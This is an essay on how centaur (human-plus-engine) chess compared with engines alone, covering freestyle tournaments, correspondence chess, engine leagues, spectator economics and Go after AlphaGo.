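In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) describes a round-nine game from that tournament, which he directed. Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but the win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. His engines scored both the check and a simpler alternative at or near 0.00. He trusted them, traded pieces and drew. In tests afterward, Houdini took 80 minutes to give the check even a slight preference, and Stockfish took three minutes. When someone entered the check and the most obvious follow-up moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.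 Günes' opponent had noticed the danger during the game because he happened to be analyzing the check with Komodo.

Humans also put their teams at a disadvantage in some ways. According to Nickel, they need time to operate the programs and can misread the output, while an engine playing alone can use all of its opponent's thinking time and reply at once if it has guessed the move. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five of the 435 games from the same tournament in which a blunder or a fault clearly changed the result. In three of them a person had entered the wrong move, a mistake that an engine playing its own moves can't make.

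### Regan's comparison with engines alone

Kenneth Regan, who developed FIDE's statistical test for cheating, also tried to measure how well the centaurs had played. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a new version of a 2010 study, compares 850 performances in the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines playing one another in the same years. A performance was one entrant's games in an event, or a ten-game segment of a longer engine match, and had to contain at least 100 moves.

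Regan graded the moves with Stockfish 4, which came out in August 2013, five years after the last of these tournaments. He ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice and by the average error per move. He calculated the error both in plain pawns and on a scale that gives less weight to errors in lopsided positions.

Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for matching moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle entrants would have taken about 25 of the top 50, give or take 3 or 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the same teams often entered several tournaments, so the performances are not fully independent. On both error measures, freestyle entrants took slightly under half of the top places. Most of the engines that beat them on these measures came from CEGT, a volunteer group that runs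 long test matches.

The difference may have arisen because centaurs chose moves on which several engines agreed, and another good engine would often choose those moves too. An occasional human blunder would then hardly change the share of matching moves but could raise the average error a lot. Time limits also differed, as the CEGT matches in this comparison gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had between 70 and 110 minutes, including the time added after each move.

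Regan worried most that his older study had graded the games with Rybka 3, when many teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. An engine is likely to rate highly the moves that its predecessor suggested. Stockfish 4 avoids most of that problem, since only its ancestor Glaurung existed when the games were played. Regan also notes that his computer rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. He compares his analysis to a net that can still measure how many particles are in the water even though most of them slip through.

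The freestyle group also included engines that entered without human help, which makes it harder to tell what the humans added. The study supports the view that centaurs were at least competitive with the best engines of 2005 to 2008, but it doesn't show that they were clearly stronger, because the measures disagree.

### The last freestyle events

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 compared centaurs and engines more directly. Thirty invited entrants played one another between February and April for $20,000 in prizes, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone.

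After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had scored 53½ points and engines 42½ in the 96 games between them. The table separates the results by engine, based on Nickel's figures. Cryptic, a private program, ran on some of the most powerful hardware in the tournament.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
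| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs had White in 54 of these games and Black in only 42, which helped them a little. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. At those rates, an equal split of colors would have given them about 54 percent, or a lead of about 30 rating points. With so few games, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true advantage could have been larger or zero.

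The centaurs won 20 of their 24 games with White. Nickel concludes that their strength lay mostly in getting an advantage from the opening, and that it almost vanished when they failed to get one. If so, they were better at using preparation than at correcting the engine during the game. The lone engines' owners also helped with the openings by choosing or building opening books, the files of stored moves that an engine plays before it starts to calculate. But a person can choose a line for a particular opponent instead of following a book automatically, as an engine does.

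Some of the lone-engine games came from people who normally played as centaurs but were busy that evening. They may have prepared their engines less carefully than full-time engine players did, which would make the centaurs look better. The centaurs had no advantage against Cryptic, whose owners specialized in engine play.

Centaurs still did best overall. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Intagrand scored 20½ points out of 29, one more than the runner-up, Alvin Alcala of the Philippines. Alcala played alone, while Intagrand was a team of four led by Anson Williams of England. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) lists a specialist in opening books and databases among Intagrand's members.

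By 2017, that lead had gone. Infinity Chess, the server that had hosted the 2014 tournament, held an "Ultimate Challenge" that spring with another $20,000 in prizes. The engine Zor won, and the best centaur, Thomas Anderson of Germany, came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias and Steamhammer, 2017), posted near the end of the event, lists results for every entrant and marks which games each had played as a centaur. Ozymandias is Juan Molina, who had also listed the blunders in 2014. He calculated that Zor was performing only 11 rating points better than Anderson.

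In Molina's list, centaurs scored a total of 209½ points in 425 games, or 49 percent. The list covers both strong and weak players and includes a few results that Molina corrected for misclicks and lost connections. Some centaurs may still have been better than an engine, but if adding a human had helped much on average, centaurs should have scored clearly above half.

Molina put the share of draws at 89 percent, compared with about 67 percent in 2014, which left few games to win. Zor had been lucky to meet two opponents rated more than 200 points below it. One of them, playing Zor four rounds after the other, followed the same losing line up to move 26 because nobody had corrected its opening book.

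The players disagreed about what this meant. In the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*, by Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias, the programmer Thomas Zipproth wrote that most wins had come from errors in opening books or from games against the few weak entrants. Another participant, Jef Kaan, insisted that he played better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and choose an aggressive move when several engines rated it as equal. Molina agreed that a centaur was still better in principle, but thought the difference was by then so small that playing as one was "more a question of style than one of strength". Anderson complained in the same thread that only a tie-break had put him third, and that games against weak opponents had influenced it.

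The Ultimate Challenge seems to have been the last freestyle tournament of its size. Infinity Chess later suspended its site.

### How long the centaurs stayed ahead

People who draw lessons from centaurs for other kinds of work often give different figures for how long centaurs stayed ahead. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, said that the era in chess "lasted barely a decade". According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that for 15 or 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, a human checking an AI's output could beat any human or AI alone.

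Amodei and Gwern can both be roughly right because they count from different years. Centaurs still had a small lead over lone engines in 2014 and had lost it by 2017. That is 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, as Amodei says, and 9 to 12 years after centaurs first met lone engines in a major tournament in 2005, which fits Gwern's estimate.

Amodei's account is weakest on the early years, because nobody held a large contest between centaurs and engines before 2005. It is still reasonable to think centaurs were ahead then, since the best players could draw matches against engines until 2003, and a good player with an engine should have been stronger than either alone. He also exaggerates the centaurs' later lead. In 2014, most games between centaurs and engines were draws, and a strong engine on fast hardware scored evenly against the centaurs.

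Centaur tournaments continued in a smaller form after Gwern thought they had stopped, and centaurs won the one in 2014. This is a problem for his suggestion that the centaur era would have been shorter if the tournaments had continued, or if anyone had worked seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue. Nothing since 2017 has tested the best centaurs against the best engines, so nobody can say exactly what year the human stopped helping.

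Cowen gave up his earlier view after seeing AlphaZero's results. In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), he wrote that such cooperation was over for now, and that one should "just let AlphaZero rip, and keep the human at bay". He thought human help might become useful again once there were several programs like AlphaZero, because their assessments would sometimes differ and a person could query them further. Several such programs now exist, and correspondence players run Leela Chess Zero beside Stockfish, but their results give little sign that this lets them win.

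Gwern estimated that the era of human-engine teams in Go lasted "a year at best", citing DeepMind's May 2017 event in Wuzhen, where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The event also included two exhibition games. In one, Gu Li and a copy of AlphaGo alternated moves against Lian Xiao and another copy, and Lian's pair won. In the other, five Chinese professionals consulted one another and lost to AlphaGo.

Neither game tested a centaur against an engine. Both pairs in the first game included AlphaGo, and the five professionals in the second had no engine. The pairs also differed from the usual centaur because the human had to play every other move for the team and could not leave the decision to AlphaGo. A weaker partner who has to choose half the moves will nearly always make the team worse. Gwern is probably right about ordinary positions, since humans were so far behind in Go by then, but that conclusion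 is inferred from AlphaGo's strength.

Much later, a person could also have helped in one kind of position. Researchers trained a program to exploit blind spots in a superhuman Go engine. The program beat the engine, although Shoresh and Loewenstein note that people could easily beat the program. A human who knew about the weakness could have warned the engine's side. Such positions are rare unless an opponent aims for them.

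### Finding the moves where a weaker partner helps

An advisor that is worse overall can still be worth listening to if someone knows when it is right. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied this with teams made entirely of programs. Maia, a program rated about 1900 that learned from human games to imitate human moves, stood in for the person. Its partner was a version of Leela that chose moves from its neural network without searching ahead.

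The team played any move the two programs agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, playing both colors from each of 500 opening positions. The table gives the average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
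| Team, Stockfish as manager with a very short search | 0.478 |
| Team, Stockfish as manager, best result with longer searches | 0.501 |
| Team, manager trained on results | 0.544 |
| Team, manager that could look ahead using the opponent's real replies | 0.799 |

Choosing at random gave a score between those of Maia and Leela. Stockfish did better as a manager, but searching deeper hardly helped. With the deepest search, it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein think deeper search added little to its managing because Stockfish judged each move as if a strong player would make all the later ones. It might approve a move that leads to a good position which Maia and Leela then misplay.

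The trained manager started with no chess knowledge and received only the position, not the moves the two programs recommended. It learned from game results which program to trust in each position. It still managed better than the much stronger chess player did, which supports Kasparov's claim that knowing how to use a machine is a separate skill from playing well.

This advantage disappeared as the partners became less equal. The researchers kept Maia the same, replaced Leela with stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. There were too few positions in which Maia was right and Leela was wrong, and the managers could not identify those positions.

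The manager that looked ahead still produced a large improvement in the most unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign that a weaker partner can contribute a lot if someone can tell when to follow it. That seems too optimistic, because this manager knew how the opponent would reply. Anyone with that knowledge could gain by choosing between almost any two sets of reasonable moves, including those of two engines. Testing the same manager with two similar engines would show how much of the gain came from Maia's humanlike play. The study also used no real people, and a person working with an engine can do more than choose between two finished suggestions.

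Another approach is to change the engine to suit its partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired strong engines with weaker ones in two team versions of chess. In one, the partner who moved was picked at random before each turn. In the other, "hand and brain", one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. An ordinary engine plans as though it will make every later move itself, so it may enter a position that its partner can't handle. The researchers built engines that took the partner's likely mistakes into account. These engines did better in the team games than an engine modeled on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker when playing alone.

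The strongest engine is not always the best partner for a weaker player who has to make some of the moves. This problem hardly arises in freestyle chess, where a team can play as well as the engine by following it on every move.

However, people sometimes find it hard to decide when to follow an engine. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* studied eight club players who each teamed up with a version of Maia rated 1500. Before each move, the player could either name a piece for Maia to move or let Maia name the piece and then move it. Players switched roles more often in complicated positions, and when unsure, many let Maia narrow down the options and then chose the move themselves. Most did not feel part of a real team, because Maia could not explain its intentions and choosing a role every move was tiring. Players who won trusted Maia more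 than those who lost did. The study was too small for firm conclusions, and the players did not know how strong Maia was.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and a single game can last more than a year. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. Correspondence chess is the largest form of organized chess in which people still play with engine help, so it is the best evidence of what a human can add today.

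Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how players used to win by doing more research than their opponents. In one game he reached a position discussed in a book on the opening. The engines of the time recommended castling, which won a pawn but led to an endgame that his opponent could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached an endgame he could win. The difference between the two endgames lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He found another new move in 2017 by playing past a point where Black appeared to win a piece.

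Better engines then made such finds much rarer. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only 2 more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves maneuvering to make Black advance one pawn. He believed he could win by forcing it forward again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. The game suggests that a person could still plan further ahead than the engines in a blocked position, though nobody can be sure the plan would have worked.

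The next final, the 33rd championship, began in November 2022 with 17 players and ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). All ten wins were against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event, and none was earned through play. The ten players who received those wins shared the title with 8½ points each. The other six living players had drawn with Dronov, as they did with everyone else, and missed the title by half a point.

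Tani (2026) says in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!" With 15 players, that is about 57 of 105 games.

We can't tell from these results whether the humans add anything. Chess players generally believe that a game without serious mistakes ends in a draw. If an engine alone already avoids every losing move, the result is a draw whether its human partner improves its play, has no effect or slightly weakens it.

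The two finals contain about 183 draws and no wins that a player earned. If 1.6 percent of such games were decisive on average, a run of 183 draws would happen about one time in 20. If the player with the better human judgment won all of those decisive games, that player would score 50.8 percent. This is an advantage of about 6 rating points, which would probably be too small to detect in these tournaments.

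The finals also have no engine-only entrants, so even if some players started winning, that would show only that they were better than other people with engines. To find out whether a person helps at all, the ICCF would have to let engines play unaided in the same event. It would also need starting positions that already put one side at some disadvantage, so that small improvements in play could change the result.

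In November 2025, Nickel began testing a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. According to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn, so the usual tie-breaks do little to separate players. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, devised the system and donated $2,000 in prizes. Thirteen players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, are playing 78 games.

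A win under Rutar's system is worth 5 points. If a game is drawn while one player has more material, that player gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1. In other draws, each player gets 2. For example, a player with a rook against a knight usually can't win, but would earn a 3–1 draw. Rutar expects this to discourage White from choosing lifeless openings, since an equal draw would be a success for Black.

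A commenter on Nickel's article objected that extra material does not always mean better winning chances. A player who sacrifices a pawn for an attack might end up with only 1 point for a sound draw, so players could stop making sacrifices. The commenter added that "Chess is not Go" and that chess positions can't simply be scored.

The trial could separate players who now finish level, but it would also change their goal. Today's engines search for a win and treat a draw with an extra pawn like any other draw. A person could therefore help by steering toward positions worth 3 points, at least until someone adapts an engine to the new rules. A good result for such a player would not prove that humans can improve moves in ordinary chess.

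Some of the best correspondence players have lost interest. Tani could find only 15 qualified people willing to play in the 34th final instead of the usual 17, and the start of the next final has been moved from late 2026 to 2027. The number of entrants in tournaments for master titles and lower ranks fell from 1,086 in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025. But the preliminary round of the world championship, where newcomers start, grew from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

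One year's increase may not last, and Tani doesn't explain it. Still, those 221 people entered a competition that let them play an engine's choice on every move, even though its last two finals had produced only draws over the board. Some may hope to find an idea that the engines miss. Others may feel like the freestyle player quoted in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread, who accepted much of the case against the format but kept playing because "it's much fun for me".

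## Engines playing alone, and what audiences pay for

Engines already play without human help wherever people want them to. They compete in leagues that run for most of the year, play enormous numbers of unwatched test games, and serve as opponents for amateurs. But they have not attracted the sponsors and spectators of human chess.

### Engine leagues, test games and computer Go

The best-known league is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which the news site Chessdom has organized since 2014. Engines advance through divisions, and the top two play a 100-game final. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. According to Chessdom, this was Stockfish's 19th title and its 12th in a row.

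In the final of early 2019, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero drew 81 of their 100 games. Finals now have fewer draws, even though engines have become much stronger and would be expected to draw more. The main reason is that the organizers choose openings in which one side already stands better, and each engine plays both sides. Without this, the games would probably be drawn about as often as those in the recent correspondence championships.

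The audience consists largely of programmers and computer chess enthusiasts. Some found the latest final predictable. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026), one fan recalled predicting a 60–40 score after 20 games and asked whether the remaining two weeks had just wasted electricity. Lichess has relayed TCEC games, including the final described in its *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*.

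Chess.com pays for a rival league, the Computer Chess Championship. In August 2018 it ran two dozen engines on its own servers for a month and streamed the games on Twitch, a live video site, along with the lines each engine was calculating. The event ended with a 200-game final. Even people who enjoy watching engines seem to want some personality from them. A Chess.com editor told Wilkenfeld that Leela had gained so many fans because it "plays superhuman chess in a human way".

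Most engine games have no spectators. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having the new version play the old one on volunteers' computers. A change that adds 2 Elo points should give the new version a score of about 50.29 percent. If 60 percent of the games are draws, a single game's result has a standard deviation of 0.316 points, and the average over N games has a standard error of 0.316/√N. It takes about 48,000 games for the gain of 0.0029 points per game to be twice that error. Such a test would be impossible if a person had to approve every move, and the approval wouldn't improve it.

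Training requires still more games. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in its nine hours of chess training. DeepMind paid for that, while Leela's and KataGo's self-play has depended heavily on volunteers with good graphics cards. Go programs also have competitions. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo started the UEC Cup in 2007, and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese technology company Tencent, won it in March 2017. These events matter to developers, but few Go fans follow them closely.

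### Practice bots and language models

Most people who play against engines are amateurs. Chess.com and similar sites offer bots, which are engines with a name, a picture and usually a limited strength. *New Tournaments, Courses, Bots And More* (2025) lists new computer opponents alongside courses and tournaments as routine additions. ChessKid (2025), Chess.com's site for children, advertises unlimited bots with its paid membership. Lichess offers computer opponents for free and pays its costs from donations. These exceeded $80,000 in December 2025, a monthly record.

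People may play bots in about a fifth of games on Chess.com, but this is only a guess based on two of the company's figures. *State of Chess*, a summary of a broadcast, gives 23.0 million games between humans on February 17, 2026, and explicitly leaves out bot games. *The Board Report* (2026) gives 2.6 billion "total games" for the first quarter, or about 28.9 million a day. The estimate assumes that this total includes bot games and that February 17 was an ordinary day. But Chess.com doesn't define the quarterly total, and one day is a poor sample.

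Players do not pay for the strongest bot, since Stockfish is free and at full strength would beat every one of them. Vinay Bhat, a grandmaster who directs Chess.com's machine learning work, said in the same broadcast that he was developing bots that choose moves "in a much more human-like manner". A beginner wants an opponent that makes plausible mistakes and gives them a fair chance of winning, preferably without waiting for another person to be available.

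Language models are a newer kind of machine player. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, held a three-day chess exhibition among eight models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes it as the launch of the Game Arena benchmark. OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models received positions as text and had no chess program to help them or check that their moves were legal.

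The Spectator judged the models "out of their depth", and Chessdom noted that they were far weaker than the engines in TCEC. Hikaru Nakamura still streamed the event, and the organizers had also lined up Carlsen and the YouTuber Levy Rozman, known as GothamChess. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle put on three more days of livestreams, adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were by then leading the chess table. Google was paying to compare AI models in public, and it hired famous human players to make the comparison worth watching.

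### Audiences and prize money

Viewing figures are available for human events, though companies count viewers differently. The table lists the largest number of people watching at once. The 2021 match figure comes from Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021), the 2024 figures from TarjeiJS's *2024 Year In Review*, and the PogChamps figure from Inven Global's *Chess viewership bigger than Overwatch on Twitch*.

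| Event | Who played | Peak viewers |
|---|---|---|
| World championship, 2021 | Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi | 613,000 |
| World championship, 2024 | Gukesh and Ding | 517,897 |
| PogChamps 3, 2021 | Internet celebrities, mostly weak players | about 370,000 |
| Candidates Tournament, 2024 | Eight grandmasters | 337,656 |
| Speed Chess Championship, 2024 | Grandmasters, in fast games | 223,229 |
| Norway Chess, 2024 | Grandmasters | 140,822 |

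These figures allow only rough comparisons. For the 2024 Candidates, Stream Hatchet, a company that tracks livestreams, found a peak of 215,000 viewers, a third lower than Chess.com's number. One likely reason is that the two counts cover different channels. The engine leagues have no comparable figures. Chessdom's history of TCEC, for instance, lists the score of every final that Stockfish has won, but no audience or prize fund.

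The difference in money is clearer. FIDE (2026) set a prize fund of $2.5 million for the match in Geneva, and its call for bids (FIDE, 2026) estimated the total budget at $8.5 million. Faster events also pay well. Carlsen earned $250,000 for winning the chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*. Chessdom's account of Stockfish's latest title mentions no prize money.

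Most of the money for the Geneva match comes from two sponsors. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, says the software company Salesforce is paying $9 million over three years (Shah 2026, *The FIDE World Championship Match 2026 venue and sponsor revealed*). The deal covers the 2026 and 2028 title matches, the women's match in 2027 and new software for FIDE. The financial group Freedom Holding is contributing about as much as Salesforce to the Geneva match. In 2024 the title sponsor was Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind had built AlphaZero.

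Sponsorship is an imperfect measure of public demand. Freedom's head, Timur Turlov, has supported many FIDE events, and some of that may be patronage. Salesforce also wants to show off its AI assistant, which answers fans' questions about the games and can direct them to a nearby tournament. But Salesforce could have sponsored TCEC for far less, and it chose a match between two 20-year-olds in a library outside Geneva. Sutovsky expects only a few hundred spectators on site but millions online.

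Engines have played for large purses against human opponents. IBM put up $1.1 million for Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue in 1997. Google offered $1 million to the winner of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in 2016, and $1.5 million for the match with Ke Jie a year later. Each company paid to find out, or to show, whether its machine could beat the best human. Once everybody knew the answer, companies had little reason to sponsor such matches, and those that followed were mostly handicap games and exhibitions.

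### Why a stronger engine cannot undercut a grandmaster

In most trades, a rival that does better work for less money takes the customers. Championship chess is an exception because the organizer is selling a contest between two people, and the moves are only part of it. If FIDE replaced Gukesh and Sindarov with two copies of Stockfish, the moves would be better and FIDE would save the $2.5 million prize fund, or 29 percent of the estimated budget, but the sponsors would leave.

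The match rules reward that contest directly, with no bonus for choosing the moves Stockfish prefers. Each player receives $200,000 for every game won, and the two share the rest of the fund equally, except in a few cases such as a tie-break. After eight games, Sindarov had won two and Gukesh none. If those remain the only decisive games, Sindarov will get $1.45 million ($400,000 plus half of the remaining $2.1 million) and Gukesh will get $1.05 million.

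Newspapers outside the chess world have covered the match in similar terms. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) leads with the players' youth. ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026), a review of the international press, found that writers repeatedly discussed the players' ages, their contrasting form and the psychological strain of a title match. An engine has no comparable story because it doesn't get nervous and a new version will replace it within months.

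Anicker concludes that spectators value players for their capacity to fight, suffer and make mistakes. Viewing figures support him, because they suggest that people don't choose broadcasts by the quality of the moves. PogChamps, in which internet celebrities learn chess and play one another badly, drew a slightly larger peak audience than the 2024 Candidates, though the two figures come from different years and sources. The figures in *Chess Stats* are easier to compare because they cover only Chess.com's own broadcasts. On Twitch, the second day of PogChamps 3 had 1.9 million views, and the longest game of the 2021 title match, which Carlsen won in 136 moves, had 1.8 million.

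Quality still matters to some extent. Most viewers would not watch two unknown beginners, and a world championship means something because the players have beaten every other human contender. But spectators compare grandmasters with other people, so a stronger engine doesn't lower a grandmaster's standing.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to anyone who sells the moves themselves. A club player who wants the best reply in a position no longer needs to pay a master, because Stockfish gives a better answer for free. Grandmasters have kept the work where the buyer wants a particular person, such as tournament play, coaching and entertainment. Stream Hatchet credits Nakamura's Twitch channel with 12.7 million hours of viewing in 2022. The whole 2021 title match had 12.6 million. Anicker quotes a player he calls H.N., evidently Nakamura, who said during the 2024 Candidates that he would not be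 playing if he couldn't make videos about his games afterward.

Chess has also been lucky, as Anicker points out, that engines have found no forced win or draw from the starting position that players could memorize. If they had, two people could play a perfect game from memory, and even games between humans would lose most of their interest.

### Did the engines make chess popular?

Shopify founder Tobi Lütke argues in Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* that interest in chess rose after the machines won. He cites FIDE data that the number of active players nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014, while open tournaments increased by 37 percent. He attributes this growth to people's admiration for what others can do within human limits.

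Lütke's figures are weak evidence that engines caused the growth, because they begin twelve years after Deep Blue's victory. FIDE was also extending its rating list to weaker players in that period, and lowered the minimum rating to 1000 in 2012. Most people on the list are amateurs, though Lütke calls them professionals, and some had probably been playing for years before FIDE began to count them.

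Chess.com has added members fastest since 2022, by which time engines had been too strong for the best humans for well over a decade. The site reached 1 million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and more than 252 million by March 31, 2026. It gained a little over 2 million members a year in the first of those periods, about 11 million in the second and more than 40 million in the third. Many accounts are inactive or duplicates, but the site also had 9.7 million daily users in early 2026, 17.7 percent more than a year before.

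*Chess is having a moment on Twitch* reports, using TwitchTracker data, that chess streams on Twitch had an average of 3,298 viewers at any moment in January 2020 and 24,048 a year later. Three things happened in between that had little to do with engine strength. The pandemic closed clubs and tournaments from March and kept people at home. Streamers with large audiences took up chess, and the first PogChamps tournament followed in June. In October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a fictional chess prodigy.

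Two averages a year apart can't separate these causes, and each probably strengthened the others. A person who liked the series could find a game on a phone in seconds and watch a grandmaster explain the opening that evening. Later growth helps somewhat to separate them. Chess.com kept adding members long after the lockdowns ended and the series left the news, so neither the lockdowns nor the series can account for the whole rise. Streaming and new stars fit the longer period better. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* links a 2024 boom in India to Gukesh's title.

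Engines did contribute by powering the evaluation bar that helps casual viewers follow a broadcast and by letting any beginner review a game for free. A bot also had a part in one surge. In January 2023 Chess.com released Mittens, a cartoon cat that taunted its opponents and could beat masters despite its listed rating of 1. Streamers played it, millions of people tried it, and the site's servers struggled with the traffic that month. The joke required the engine to play for itself, but not to be the best in the world, since a far weaker program would have beaten most visitors just as easily.

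The popularity of playing and the popularity of watching can also diverge. In the first quarter of 2026, *The Board Report* shows registrations up 23.8 percent from a year earlier and games up 14.5 percent, while impressions on Chess.com's social media fell by 34 percent. Part of the fall came from the company moving some of its event coverage to other accounts. A test of Lütke's claim would have to specify whether it is about playing or watching.

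The chess record establishes only that superhuman engines did not destroy the demand for human play, and that chess has grown enormously alongside them. To argue that the engines caused this growth, one would want to see similar growth in another game after such engines arrived.

### Go since AlphaGo

Go has done much worse than chess. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and shops in South Korea sold more Go boards and books for a while, but the excitement did not last. In 2024, Myongji University decided to stop admitting students to the Go studies department it had opened in 1997. The university had financial problems, but it also cited falling interest in the game.

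Corporate sponsors in South Korea have been steadier. The Samsung Cup and the LG Cup, two of the main international tournaments, kept their winner's prize at 300 million won, a little over $200,000, for years after AlphaGo. Inflation reduced the prize's value each year, but only gradually.

The decline in Go is clearest in Japan. The Japan Productivity Center, which surveys leisure activities every year, estimated that about 2.5 million people played Go in 2015 and about 1.3 million in 2022. Newspapers sponsor the leading Japanese titles, so the professional association, the Nihon Ki-in, depends heavily on their money. In 2023 the Mainichi newspaper reduced the winner's prize for the Honinbo, the oldest title, from 28 million yen to 8.5 million, shortened the final from seven games to five and abolished the league that had selected the challenger.

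AlphaGo explains little of this decline. Japan had more than 10 million Go players in the early 1980s, so the game had lost most of them before 2016. Its players are old on average, and newspapers have been losing readers and revenue for unrelated reasons. Shogi also acquired superhuman engines in the 2010s, but the same survey shows a much smaller fall, from about 5.3 million players in 2015 to 4.6 million in 2022. Shogi had a bigger star than any in Japanese Go, Sota Fujii, who turned professional at 14 and won his first 29 professional games.

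In China, by contrast, sponsorship at least has grown. In 2023 the city of Quzhou began hosting the Lanke Cup, a new international tournament with a first prize of 1.8 million yuan, or about $250,000. Chinese officials have spoken of tens of millions of Go players, but such counts include anyone who knows the rules, and China has no data series comparable to Japan's. A rise in children's classes would be hard to attribute to AI, because Chinese parents were paying for Go lessons long before AlphaGo.

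So three countries got the same engines at about the same time and had different results. This counts equally against the idea that superhuman AI makes a game popular by itself and the idea that it ruins one. A game's stars, sponsors and young players seem to matter more, and chess was lucky with all three after 2020 in a way that Go was not.

### Lee Sedol's retirement and the loss of fun

Lee Sedol is the best-known player to quit because of AI. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told Yonhap News Agency that even if he became the best player in the world again, there would be an entity he could not defeat. In later interviews, he said he had learned Go as an art that two people create together, and that he no longer enjoyed it once machines could provide the answers.

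AI was probably not Lee's only reason for retiring. He had talked about it as early as 2013, three years before he played AlphaGo. He was also in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' organization over the share of prize money it deducted, and younger players had overtaken him. He played his farewell match that December against an engine, the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, then lost the second on even terms and the third with the handicap.

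Most of Lee's rivals kept playing after he retired. Shin Jinseo, who was 19 at the time, has built his career on learning from the same kind of program. The two may have felt differently because Lee had spent twenty years helping to decide what good Go was, while Shin could learn from engines from the start of his best years.

Chess players have made similar complaints. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, Sam Kahn, an editor who played tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, writes that the best part used to come after the game, when the two opponents argued over what they should have done and bystanders of any strength joined in. When he returned to tournament play, he and an opponent drew a game they both enjoyed. Afterward, the opponent entered their moves into an engine, which listed their blunders. Kahn concludes that the fun has gone out of chess, because most people never played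 to produce the best possible moves.

Professionals describe a related loss. Judit Polgár told Wilkenfeld that the computer often showed her she had "creative ideas, but not necessarily good ones". The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave warned that players who get too used to reading engine analysis may find that "your brain will not switch on" at the board. Neither stopped using engines for that reason.

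Kahn's conclusion is too broad. People play billions of games a year, which would be unlikely if the game had stopped being fun, and many newer players have never known chess without engines. But those totals don't measure whether the conversation after a game has become poorer, which is what he misses most. Two amateurs can still argue about their game before checking it on a phone, though a grandmaster preparing for the next round has less choice. One reader of his essay compared such amateurs to people who go fishing to spend a day on the water and don't mind that others use sonar.

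## What people have argued from chess about AI agents

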